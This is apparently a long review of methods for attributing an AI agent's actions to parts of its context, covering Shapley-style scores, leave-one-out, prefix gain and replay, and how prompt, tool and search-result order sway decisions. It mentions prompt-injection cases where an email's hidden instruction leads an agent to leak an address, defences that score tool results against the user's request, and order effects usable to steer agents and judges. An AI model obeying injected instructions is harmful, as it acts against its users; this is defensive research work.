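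Suppose three sources have ratings of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 for one key point. All three cover the first 0.3, so each gets 0.1 for it. The two stronger sources split the next 0.4, getting 0.2 each, and the strongest alone gets the last 0.3. The Shapley values are therefore 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which add up to the best rating, 1.0. Sorting the ratings and working upwards gives the exact answer without listing any coalitions.

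On the MuSiQUE set of multi-step questions, MaxShapley used 5.4% as many tokens as the exact calculation. Its top-ranked sources had an overlap of 0.88 with those that human annotators marked as relevant, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kernel SHAP, a common approximation that fits a weighted linear formula to sampled subsets, needed 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality. Patel and colleagues report that Nematov and colleagues had found Kernel SHAP the best of several Shapley approximations for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents supplied by a search step.

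Adding a source to a coalition in MaxShapley moves no text, because the coalition exists only in the arithmetic. This removes the confound from the averaging step. The drawback is that the scores reflect a model's assessment of how well a source supports the answer, and a source can support an answer without having influenced it.

The order of the sources can still affect the model calls that come before the arithmetic. In a test on 30 questions, MaxShapley's overlap with the human labels was 0.12 higher when the relevant sources came first than when all sources were in random order. Patel and colleagues therefore shuffle the sources before every model call in their experiments.

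Their exact calculation also stores each coalition's score under a sorted list of its members and reuses it whenever another joining order produces the same set. Within a run, a coalition is therefore likely to be scored in one random arrangement rather than averaged over several. The sampling methods store scores under unsorted lists, so the same set can have several entries. In a trial on ten questions, unsorted storage tripled token use.

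### Prompt fields and Banzhaf values

The Banzhaf value uses the same marginal contributions as the Shapley value but gives every coalition equal weight:

βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

In the toy prompt, the Banzhaf values are −0.25, +1.75 and −1.25, the same as the weights of the unpenalised linear fit over all eight subsets. They add up to 0.25, but the full prompt has a value of 0, so efficiency no longer holds. Each earlier document is still present in half of the coalitions, so each document's average slot is unchanged, and the first document still always comes first.

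The Shapley and Banzhaf values differ in how much weight they give to the prompt that the agent actually read. Comparing the full prompt with the prompt without document i has weight 1/n in the Shapley value and 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ in the Banzhaf value. With ten documents, the weights are 1/10 and 1/512. This is why N's error is slightly larger under Shapley (−1/3) than under Banzhaf (−1/4). An error that appears mainly in short prompts would not shrink in this way under Banzhaf.

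Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, used Banzhaf values to study anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a recently seen number. Each prompt contained a random number, either low or high, a question about whether a certain share of United Nations members was above or below it, and a request to guess the share. The players were four fields of the prompt: the opening scene, the comparison, the final question and the number itself. Four fields give only 16 subsets, so Valencia-Clavijo could compute exact values for each answer from 0% to 100%.

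A fixed template sets the order of the fields, and an absent field becomes an empty string. Later text therefore moves up, but the template's punctuation remains. Without the number, for example, the first sentence ends with "landed on" followed by a full stop. The number also appears twice in the template, so a single player occupies two positions.

Across six small, older models, the high number usually raised the expected answer, by a median of about 7 percentage points. The number's Banzhaf value didn't always rise with the expected answer, and for GPT-Neo-125M it often fell. Something other than position could explain this. The summary averages the values for all 101 answers, so it measures whether the number makes percentages in general more probable, not whether it favours high ones. Also, only one of the eight comparisons behind each value uses the complete prompt, where the shift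 in the answer appeared.

### Joining first and joining last

Along with each Shapley value, Mohammadi reports the player's contribution when it joins first, with no other player present, and its contribution when it joins last, which is its leave-one-out score. Here too, "first" and "last" refer only to the order of joining, so a price in the middle of the question stays there in both cases.

The study concerns market research in which language models stand in for survey respondents. Flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, flight B costs $350 and takes two, and the model answers with one letter. The score is the logarithm of the odds of A against B, so positive numbers favour A. The players are the question's 49 words, values, punctuation marks and line breaks, with an underscore in place of each absent word. Since 49 players have far too many coalitions to list, Mohammadi sampled 1,000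 joining orders, which takes up to 50,000 prompts per question. For Meta's Muse Glimmer, the results included these:

| Text | Joining first | Shapley value | Joining last |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$200" (flight A) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.88 |
| "5 hours" (flight A) | 0.25 | −0.20 | −1.94 |
| "$350" (flight B) | −0.25 | −0.03 | 1.50 |
| "2 hours" (flight B) | 0.06 | −0.37 | −2.31 |
| "B." (end of the instruction) | −4.94 | −1.30 | −2.00 |

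Removing any price or travel time from the complete question changed the score by 1.5 to 2.3, several times its Shapley value. The Shapley value also averages over prompts in which most words are underscores, where a lone price means little. For "$350", even the sign differs, because flight B's high price clearly favours flight A in the complete question but has a slightly negative Shapley value. The last column is a better guide to what the model relied on in the prompt it was given.

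The underscores keep the words in order, though not at their exact token positions, so shifts in position probably explain little of the gap between the columns. The presence or absence of other words probably explains more. For Qwen 3.8 27B, Mohammadi also tried deleting absent words, replacing them with random tokens, and measuring the answer on other scales. The prices and travel times had received a median of 19.1% of all credit, ignoring sign, and this figure stayed between 16.4% and 24.6% under the alternatives. The scores of individual words could still have changed within that share.

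The choice of players made a larger difference. Grouping the words of the same questions into ten phrases raised the median share to 40.8%, partly because the credit for a phrase such as "costs $200" also includes the credit for the words around the price. Treating everything except the four values as a single player raised it to 64.7%. Likewise, the Shapley value of an agent's tool output can differ from the sum of the values of its sentences.

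In a second set of calculations, the players were small edits to a complete question, so every coalition was a normal, readable prompt. One edit put the two flight options on a single line instead of two. It raised Muse Glimmer's score by 0.38 when it was the only edit and lowered it by 0.38 when the other nine wording and formatting edits were already in place. Its Shapley value was −0.08. A value near zero can therefore mean that a player has no effect, or that its effects in different prompts cancel out. Comparing the player's contributions when it joins first and when it joins last helps to distinguish these cases.

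## Attributing an agent's actions to its earlier steps

An agent takes each step in response to the ones before it, so the steps of a trajectory have one natural order, unlike documents from a search engine, which could be given to a model in almost any order. Some attribution methods for agents delete steps without accounting for this order, as if the steps were documents. Others reveal the trajectory one step at a time, or restart the agent from an earlier point and let it continue.

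### Pairs, formats and repeats

If an investigator deletes a tool output but leaves the call in place, the agent appears to have asked for something and received nothing. Support for the target action may then fall because of the broken exchange as well as the missing information. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, prevent this by treating a call and its output as one component. The combined component is longer, so removing it shifts the surrounding text further, and its score doesn't separate the effect of the call from that of the output.

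Messages also have roles, such as system, user, assistant or tool. Deleting a user message can leave two assistant messages side by side, a sequence that may be rare in the model's training data. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) looks for faulty steps by writing the task and all the steps so far into a single user message. The step being scored always comes last, and the software drops the oldest steps when the text exceeds 8,192 tokens. Using a single message avoids gaps in the sequence of roles, but the agent didn't act on a history in that format.

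Role labels may strongly affect how a model responds to a claim. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers moved wrong claims, word for word, from a model's own reasoning to a user, tool or memory message. Models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. An edit that changes a message's role could therefore change support without removing any information.

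Agents also copy information from earlier steps into later ones. In one example from A3Bench, the benchmark Liu and colleagues built for *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, a customer asks a shop's agent to find a new address in the order history. The ZIP code 77242 first appears in a tool output at step 12. The agent uses it at step 17 to redirect a pending order and at step 18 to update the account. Deleting step 12 leaves the code in step 17, so step 12 could score close to zero as a cause of the account update, even though the agent got the code from it.

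Later text can carry a fact without repeating it in words. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) copied internal values from one run of a file-handling agent into another to find which parts of the history carried a fact to the agent's command. Values from the first observation had the largest effect in earlier layers, while values from later turns had the largest effect in the middle layers. This suggests that the fact had spread into the model's representations of later text. Deleting the original text removes these traces, because the model recomputes everything after the cut, but it leaves any written copies of the fact in later text.

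### Re-scoring a frozen history or re-running the agent

Leave-one-out removes one step from the recorded history and re-scores the agent's action with every other step unchanged. Re-running instead changes a step and lets the agent continue from there. In the ZIP code example, re-scoring estimates how much the tool output at step 12 supported the account update, given everything the agent wrote afterwards. Re-running estimates how often the agent would still have updated the account if step 12 had gone differently.

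Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, takes the second approach. The software restores the state before a chosen step, makes a change and runs the agent forward several times to obtain a distribution of outcomes. It offers five kinds of change:

- draw the agent's action again from the same model;
- force a particular action;
- replace a tool's result;
- edit the history;
- switch to another model from that step onward.

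Shah bases attribution on the first of these. If resampling the decision to issue a refund usually leads to no refund, that decision mattered. A new action replaces the old one, so there is no gap for the surrounding text to close. But the new action may be longer or shorter, and all the later steps are also new.

Redrawing an early step also redraws the steps after it, so an irrelevant step that comes before the decisive one appears to have an effect. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, demonstrates this with an artificial chain of four steps, each of which produces 0 or 1. The retrieval step is a fair coin flip, the execution step copies its result with probability 0.9, and the outcome is the average of the two. The other two steps don't affect the outcome. In the recorded run, retrieval and execution both produced 1, so the outcome was 1. The table shows the average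 change in the outcome when each step is redrawn.

| Redrawn step | Later steps drawn afresh | Later steps reuse the recorded randomness | Later steps held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle step before retrieval | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Idle step after retrieval | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Execution | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When later steps are resampled, the first idle step has exactly the same effect as the retrieval. Mahale proves that this happens in every run of the chain, so no effect-size threshold could separate the two steps. To address this, Shah selects the latest step whose effect is still statistically distinguishable from zero. In 60 test runs, this rule always selected the execution step. Selecting the step with the largest effect when randomness is reused gave the retrieval in 52 of those runs. Mahale regards both answers as defensible, because Shah's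 rule identifies the point at which the outcome became inevitable, while the largest-effect rule identifies the step whose own action made the difference.

The calculation in the last column is the closest to re-scoring a frozen history. It holds the execution step at 1 even when the retrieval is changed to 0, although the execution step would then have produced 1 only one time in ten. Deleting a step from a frozen trajectory has the same weakness, because it keeps later steps that the agent might rarely have taken without the deleted one. Mahale avoids removing steps altogether, because removal gives the system inputs unlike those it normally receives.

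Restarting an agent from a saved state can also change what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored it and continued with a fixed script in place of a language model. The restored runs diverged from the original in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved state omitted the random number generator's position, and restoring that too removed every divergence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also point out that Shah tested Causal Agent Replay's attributions only on two synthetic models and gave no figure for how faithfully it reproduces recorded actions.

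Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, subtract the effect of restarting. They run the agent five times after a replacement action and five times after its own original action, using the same procedure at the same step:

effect of the replacement = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

If the agent succeeded in four of five runs with the replacement and one of five with the original action, the effect would be 60 percentage points. Subtracting the original action's success rate accounts for the agent's chance of recovering unaided and for any effect of the restart itself.

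Re-running the agent requires a working copy of its environment, because real tools could send emails or move money again. An investigator with only a log has to re-score the logged actions, which reintroduces the positional confound.

### Prefix gain

Qian and colleagues begin with whole steps. They divide the trajectory into components C₁, C₂ and so on, each of which is one observation or one action, and reveal them to the model in order. After each one they measure support for the recorded final action. The change is the component's prefix gain:

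gᵢ = log p(action | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(action | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

In the leaked-address case, the largest gain came when the model received the email with the hidden instruction. In another case, a financial assistant told to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The largest gain there came from an earlier message in which the user said an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800.

A prefix gain is a component's leave-one-out score in a trajectory cut off right after that component, with everything before it left in place. The component therefore always comes directly before the decision, however early it occurred in the full trajectory. In the earlier example with outputs of 200, 500, 300 and 100 tokens, the first output ended 900 tokens before the decision, but its prefix gain measures its effect at a distance of zero.

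Adding a component also moves the earlier ones further from the decision. When the 300-token third output is added, the gap between the second output and the decision grows from 0 to 300 tokens. If the second output loses influence as a result, that loss lowers the third output's attribution score.

The toy prompt has the same problem. Support starts at 0, stays at 0 after the weather report (N), rises to 2 after the policy page (A), and returns to 0 after the contrary record (B).

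| Output | Prefix gain | Prefix gain, slots kept | Positional part |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, weather report | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, policy page | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| B, contrary record | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Prefix gain gives N its correct score of 0, unlike leave-one-out and the Shapley value. When A is added, it is in the second of two slots, so it has full weight, which it didn't have in the prompt the agent acted on. Adding B puts A in the weak middle slot, which accounts for half of B's score. These gains match the first row of the Shapley table because prefix gain uses only the joining order N, A, B, while the Shapley value averages over all six orders.

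Using chronological order helps with repeated information. If two documents give the same release date, the first gets all the credit, whereas leave-one-out gives both zero. In the ZIP code example, the gain should go to step 12. But if the agent relied on the later copy, a prefix gain can't show it.

Many of these prompts are also unlike any the agent would have acted on. For example, to score a refund against the first few steps, the investigator may place the refund call directly after the customer's greeting. About half the prefixes end on one of the agent's own actions, such as a tool call with no output yet. Adding the output may raise support for the refund partly because another action can now follow naturally.

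The first component has no predecessor, and the formula starts with the second. Yet the user's request, labelled Step 1, has the highest score in two of the eight cases. The software presumably compares it with some baseline, such as an empty prompt or the system instructions alone, and its gain would depend heavily on that choice.

### Drop and Hold

Once prefix gain has picked out a component, Qian and colleagues score its sentences. Let P be the trajectory up to and including the chosen component, and s one of its sentences:

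Drop(s) = log p(action | P) − log p(action | P without s)

Hold(s) = log p(action | s) − log p(action | P)

Drop is high if the action needs the sentence, and Hold is high if the sentence is enough to produce the action. Qian and colleagues add the two. Support under the full prefix P appears once with each sign, so it cancels:

Drop(s) + Hold(s) = log p(action | s) − log p(action | P without s)

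The combined score therefore compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence. Suppose the chosen component is the 500-token output from the earlier example and the sentence has 25 tokens. The prefix ends at token 1,700, so the calculation compares a prompt of 25 tokens with one of 1,675. In the short prompt, the sentence starts at position zero, with no system instructions, tool descriptions or user request. A sentence that contains the tool's name or one of its arguments could score well there simply because the action repeats those words.

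| Score | Prompts it compares | What stands between the span and the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out on a step | Full trajectory, and the same without the step | All later steps |
| Prefix gain | Trajectory up to the step, and up to the step before | Nothing |
| Drop | Trajectory up to the chosen step, and the same without one sentence | The rest of that step |
| Hold | The sentence alone, and the trajectory up to the chosen step | Nothing in the first prompt, the rest of the step in the second |

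The evaluation used eight trajectories, seven of which the team designed. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct generated them and also supplied the support values. Five people independently marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and only sentences that all five marked counted as correct. Drop and Hold together ranked a correct sentence first in 93.75% of tests, while leave-one-out and ContextCite each did so in 81.25%.

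The two percentages correspond to 15/16 and 13/16, so they probably differ by two components out of sixteen. The test also starts after prefix gain has chosen the components, so it doesn't measure how well prefix gain chooses them. The annotators judged causes by reading the text, as a reader of the case studies would.

### Finding the source of an action in A3Bench

Two larger benchmarks test prefix gain on whole steps. A3Bench contains 1,396 questions about recorded actions in simulated customer service and in AgentDojo, a test environment in which attackers hide instructions in what an agent reads. There are four kinds of questions: which policy governed an action, where a parameter came from, how an earlier failure led to a later action, and what led to an unsafe action. The correct answer is the source, meaning the step at which the relevant information first took effect. In the main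 subset, the median history has 23 steps and the source is 5 steps before the action.

GPT-4.1 took the actions in that subset, and small open models supplied the support values. The table gives results on 1,041 held-out questions. Each cell shows the percentage of cases in which the correct source ranked first, followed by the percentage in which it ranked in the top three.

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B |
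|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 45.2 / 62.4 | 32.5 / 50.8 | 34.3 / 52.0 |
| ContextCite | 42.4 / 57.8 | 37.6 / 54.3 | 36.9 / 55.1 |
| Prefix gain | 25.9 / 57.2 | 0.1 / 41.9 | 6.5 / 51.2 |

None of these three methods takes the question as input. Each produces one ranking per action, so it can't be right about both the policy behind a cancellation and the source of the reservation number if the policy and the number came from different steps. This limitation affects all three methods equally, so it doesn't explain why prefix gain does so much worse.

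The Granite result is especially odd because prefix gain ranked the correct source first for only one of 1,041 questions, yet placed it in the top three for 41.9% of them. Poor labels are an unlikely cause, because the pattern remained after Liu and colleagues left out every question whose label a reviewer had flagged. They offer no explanation. One possible explanation, inferred from the numbers, is that the same unit, such as the opening message, nearly always ranks first. Support for a detailed tool call may rise steeply as soon as the model has any conversation to go on, whatever its content. If that unit is rarely the correct source, the correct source would rarely rank first but could still often rank second or third. Listing which unit ranked first for each question would show whether this is what happened.

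Liu and colleagues' own method leaves the history intact. It measures how sensitive the model's preference for the recorded action is to small changes in each token's internal representation. To score a step, it adds up the values for the step's tokens and divides by the square root of their number. The final form also uses the wording of the question, but they tested a version without it too. They compared methods by mean reciprocal rank, which counts a first place as 1, a second as 1/2, and so on. Avoiding deletion did not always produce a better ranking. The version without the question scored 0.55 with Granite and 0.57 with SmolLM3, ahead of ContextCite's 0.49 and 0.50, but with Qwen it scored only 0.37, compared with 0.56 for leave-one-out.

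### Near and distant causes

Chen and colleagues compared leave-one-out with prefix gain, which they call incremental attribution, on a benchmark of 1,351 trajectories. Each trajectory ends in an ordinary action that serves the user's task, an unsafe action, or a refusal, and has one component labeled as the primary cause. Language models produced and checked the labels, with human review. A cause is near if it comes directly before the target and distant if anything lies between them. The table shows how often each method ranked the cause first.

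| Target | Cause | Trajectories | Leave-one-out | Prefix gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task action | near | 117 | 100% | 100% |
| Task action | distant | 292 | 12.0% | 46.9% |
| Unsafe action | near | 189 | 85.2% | 41.3% |
| Unsafe action | distant | 342 | 36.8% | 30.1% |
| Refusal | near | 205 | 94.6% | 18.0% |
| Refusal | distant | 204 | 44.6% | 12.7% |

With all rows pooled, leave-one-out found 92% of near causes and 30% of distant ones, while prefix gain found 45% and 32%. The perfect scores in the first row mean little, because in those trajectories the methods usually had only a system message and a user request to choose between.

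A near cause is the last component before the target, so leave-one-out and prefix gain both compare the full prompt with one that stops a component earlier. They calculate the same difference, except that leave-one-out divides it by the target's length, which can't affect the ranking. Yet leave-one-out ranked the near cause of a refusal first in 94.6% of cases, and prefix gain in only 18.0%. The gap must come from the scores of the other components. Under prefix gain, an earlier component usually produced a larger gain when it was added.

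When prefix gain didn't rank the cause of these refusals first, it usually ranked only one component above it. Its mean reciprocal rank on these refusals was 0.554. The cause wasn't first in 82% of cases, and the average for those cases was about 0.456, close to the 0.5 given for second place. The cause must have been second in at least seven in ten of them. This fits the suggestion that one early unit takes first place in A3Bench. It would also fit prefix gain's better results on task actions, if that unit is often the user's original request and the request is the cause of those actions.

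Between near and distant causes, leave-one-out fell 48 percentage points on unsafe actions and 50 on refusals, while prefix gain fell 11 and 5. Prefix gain scores every component right next to the decision, so a component's distance in the real trajectory can't weaken its score. But prefix gain also started from a much lower level, so it had less room to fall. Leave-one-out's decline may also not be due to position alone, because the agent has more time to repeat the content of a distant cause. For example, after a user's request has led to several tool calls, those calls may reveal most of what the user wanted, even with the request deleted.

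### A value moved from the request to a tool result

Security researchers use leave-one-out scores to compare two parts of a trajectory directly. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, score the user's request and each tool result by how much the agent's proposed action depends on them:

score of X = [log p(action | C) − log p(action | C without X)] / number of tokens in the action

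A small model, such as Gemma-3-12B, supplies the probabilities. Dividing each score by the action's length makes short and long tool calls comparable. The quantity of interest is the margin, the request's score minus the tool result's score.

Deleting the request rearranges the prompt differently from deleting a tool result, so the margin includes the difference between the two positional effects. These effects could partly cancel or add up.

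Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, rebuilt this score from its published description and tested it on 24 matched pairs of prompts. In one pair, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. The user states Alice's account number in one version, and a banking tool returns it in the other. The transfer, the account number and the user's permission are the same in both.

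Moving the value from the request to the tool result lowered the margin in all 24 cases with both scoring models. The margin fell by an average of 1.18 with Llama-3.3-70B and 1.01 with Gemma-3-12B, measured in log probability per token of the action. With Llama, the request's score fell by 0.43 on average and the tool result's rose by 0.75. With Gemma, the request's score fell by 0.53 and the tool result's rose by 0.48. Ahad and colleagues traced 99.7% of the Llama shift and 96.4% of the Gemma shift to the part of the action that contained the moved value.

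A leave-one-out score should change when the needed information moves to another message, so much of this shift is probably legitimate. But moving the value from the request to a tool result also put it closer to the decision. Separating the effect of source from that of position would require another version of each prompt, in which the tool still supplies the value but its result is as far from the decision as the request is.

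## How far the order of context changes decisions and attribution scores

In the test by Ahad and colleagues, how much the shorter distance to the decision could have mattered depends on how sensitive the model is to the order of its context. If a model responded identically to every arrangement of the same text, deleting a span would change support only by removing information, and there would be no positional confound. Researchers can measure this sensitivity in real models by rearranging a prompt without changing its wording.

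### Position in long prompts

*Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) credits *Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2023) with identifying models' weakness with information in the middle of a prompt. The literature review in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites later findings that the shape and size of this effect vary with the model, task and prompt length.

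Some recent models still show very large effects. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models prompts of about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens, with a school maths problem either at the end or in the middle. For prompts filled with other maths problems and their worked solutions, the table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle.

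| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −86 | −84 | −94 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −12 | −24 | −88 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −12 | −20 | −34 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −8 | −16 | −32 |
| Kimi k2.5 | +4 | 0 | −6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −2 | +2 |

Each accuracy was measured on only 50 problems. After correction for 27 comparisons, six of the drops are statistically significant: all three for Qwen, and the drops at 64,000 tokens for MiMo-v2-Flash, GLM-4.7-FlashX and MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

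The surrounding text mattered as much as the position. When the other problems had no solutions, even the four newest models lost 16 to 56 points. With unrelated prose from Wikipedia and news sites, three of the five older models stayed within 4 points at every length.

This experiment moves the question rather than the evidence for an answer. The prompt is full of maths problems, so the model has to work out which one to solve, and the one right before its answer is the obvious candidate. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle condition matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% in the end condition. Much of the drop therefore probably reflects confusion about which problem to solve. An agent can face a similar difficulty, since the user's request is often near the top of a long trajectory and later tool outputs may contain other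 requests.

Moving the evidence has a much smaller effect on accuracy. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and placed that document at five points in the list. In English, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. With 500 questions, a 2-point gap is about ten answers. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4's gap was 6.2 points. Li and colleagues also report that position has almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering.

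Average accuracy doesn't show how many individual decisions changed, which matters because attribution explains a single decision. If a new order turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though twenty decisions have changed. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, counted these changes after moving an unchanged block of five worked examples around the prompt. Placing the block after the question instead of before it changed more than 30% of the answers in some question-answering tasks without improving accuracy. Larger models generally changed fewer answers.

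### Models that favour different positions

Models may favour early or late text. Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025), in *Position of Uncertainty*, compared Qwen2.5-7B with Llama 3 8B in five languages and found that the preferred position depended mostly on the model. Qwen favoured late positions, contrary to earlier claims that transformers generally favour early text. *Mixing Matters* (2026) tested several model families on the same ten documents. All the families did better when the evidence was at the end, but they differed in how well they used evidence at the beginning. Changing the prompt's layout could alter these patterns as much as switching model families.

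So no single correction for position can work for every model. If a closed model is influenced more by early text and the small model that scores its actions is influenced more by late text, a deletion could shift their scores in opposite directions.

### The same tool outputs in two orders

*ChronosAttack* (Vashagh, 2026) tested how the order of tool outputs affects an agent's choice between three options. In one scenario, the agent chose a cloud-backup provider after receiving outputs about reliability, risk and cost. In another, it chose a shipping partner from outputs about delivery, claims and price. Each model received all three outputs in a single call, with identical wording in both orders. The prompt also included an instruction not to treat an output's position as a sign of importance. The table shows how often each model chose one particular option, in ten runs per order.

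| Model | Backup, reliability first | Backup, reliability last | Shipping, delivery first | Shipping, delivery second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% | 60% | 90% |

Claude's complete reversal is very unlikely to be chance, even with so few runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is less certain, because a gap at least as wide as one run against six would occur about 6% of the time if order made no difference. The effects may be smaller in the shipping scenario because the two orders there differ only by a swap of neighbouring outputs, while in the backup scenario the reliability output moves from first place to last.

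Vashagh had selected these orders while working with GPT-5.6 Sol and reused them for the other models, so the results don't show the effect of a typical rearrangement. A separate test of the backup scenario covered all six possible orders. In each of ten repetitions, Claude chose one option under three orders and another option under the other three. If every choice had been a coin flip, an even split would occur in 31% of repetitions, and the chance of ten in a row would be about 1 in 100,000. Claude's choice was therefore probably close to fixed for each order.

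The order of outputs can have a different effect when models receive them one at a time. When Gemini could revise a provisional choice after each output, its share in the backup scenario fell from 100% to 6.7% between the two orders, with 30 runs each, although the same reordering had made no difference in a single call. Earlier provisional choices stay in the history, so an early output can influence the decision through what the agent wrote about it. Reordering the outputs in a frozen log would leave those choices unchanged.

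Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, found order effects in judge models, which supervise agents. These models read a proposed tool call with the relevant policy and evidence, then allow it, block it or refer it to the user. When the same evidence came in a different order, six of seven judges changed their decisions on 17% to 91% of 98 proposed actions. The seventh, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed its decision on 7%. Bounite and Iklassov treat such changes as evidence of an order effect only where they exceed the changes between two runs with the same order.

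An order experiment can be misleading without a comparison to repeated runs in the same order. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026), which measures how much models' relevance grades depend on document order, leaves GPT-5.4 out of its main stability measure because the model's grades varied even when the order stayed the same.

In medical diagnosis, reordering the evidence often changed the outcome, sometimes even when it barely changed the probabilities the models stated. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received evidence about a patient step by step. Reordering the evidence before a chosen point, while leaving everything after it unchanged, altered between 29.0% and 52.9% of final outcomes, depending on the model. Some runs ended before that point. In the pairs of runs that reached it, most models assigned very similar probabilities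 to the candidate diagnoses under both orders, yet 6.2% to 20.6% of these pairs still ended in different outcomes. Some of these differences may be random variation, but when several diagnoses are almost equally likely, a small change in their probabilities can also change the final diagnosis.

### Lists of tools and search results

The order of the tool list can decide which tool an agent calls. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models a request and two tools with identical descriptions, and required them to call exactly one. They chose the first-listed tool in about 86% of trials. In an exploratory test of several models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite preference and chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time.

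The effect of tool order shrank when there was a reason to choose one tool over another. For GPT-5.4-nano, the gap fell from 72 points when the tools had identical descriptions to 47 when the descriptions were equivalent but worded differently. It was zero when one tool didn't cover the region or language that the request needed. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), an audit of models that handle images as well as text, also found no effect of tool order when the request made clear which tool to use.

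Bounite and Iklassov varied the order of tools in a security benchmark with 400 test cases. Reordering changed the result of up to 17% of the cases for a given agent, but the overall rate moved by at most 5 points because opposite changes cancelled out. When two runs listed a case's tools in the same order, the result was always the same. Sorting every list in one direction instead of the other moved the overall rate of some agents by up to 19 points, because the benchmark's naming scheme then put the same kind of tool first in every case.

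The order of search results also influences what an agent reads. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small collections of documents about invented people and events. The first page of results always had the same three documents, with one supporting the correct answer, one supporting a wrong answer, and one neutral. The agent could make three tool calls to search or open documents. In nine of the ten models, putting the wrong document ahead of the correct one led to detectably more wrong answers. The increase ranged from 7.6 points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax M2.5. GLM-5 declined to choose an answer in 89% of its trials, which limited how large its increase could be.

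When Xiao and Yu instead put all the evidence into the prompt in full, they found no effect of the first document in nine of the ten models. Search was not the only difference between the two tests, because the other documents were also shuffled separately in each version of the full prompt. Still, the agents' reading habits explain part of the difference in results. With the wrong document first, Claude Opus 5 opened the correct document in 58 of 200 trials and never gave the wrong answer in those 58. In the other 142, it gave the wrong answer 43% of the time. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66% of trials even after opening the correct document.

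For a model like Opus 5, the order of search results mainly affects which evidence ends up in the trajectory. An investigator who re-scores a frozen log can't detect this effect, because the log contains only the documents the agent opened. Re-running the agent from the search would reveal it, but then both the order and the evidence would differ between runs.

### Whether attribution scores move as well

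If support for an action depends on the order of the context, the attribution scores computed from it can too. The scores may change little, however, if a new order raises or lowers support by similar amounts under the full and edited prompts. Few studies have directly measured how order affects the scores, and their results are mixed.

Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, computed Shapley-style scores for the ten documents that three models used to answer questions. When the documents were in the search system's order, with the best match first, the first ones scored higher on average. Position could explain this, but the first documents were also likely to be the most relevant. The prompt also described the documents as "ranked from highest to lowest relevance", which could have led the models to rely more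 on the first ones.

After Randl and colleagues shuffled the documents, the average score was about the same in every slot. A general preference for the first slot should have appeared in these averages, because the first document in a prompt comes first in every coalition that contains it. The documents averaged only 50 to 90 words, and they suggest that the models could take in such short prompts completely. But the averages can't show whether an individual document's score stayed the same when it moved, because gains from being first on some questions could cancel out losses on others.

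*How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues, 2026) compares scores for the same documents in their usual order and in four shuffled orders, using three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It scores each document by the total attention it receives from the words of the search query, rather than by ablation.

Kendall's τ between the rankings was 0.18 to 0.29, where 1 means that two rankings are identical and unrelated rankings average 0. At 0.29, about 64% of document pairs kept their relative order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Subtracting the attention each document received when the query was just "N/A" raised τ to between 0.30 and 0.49. At 0.49, about a quarter of the pairs still changed order.

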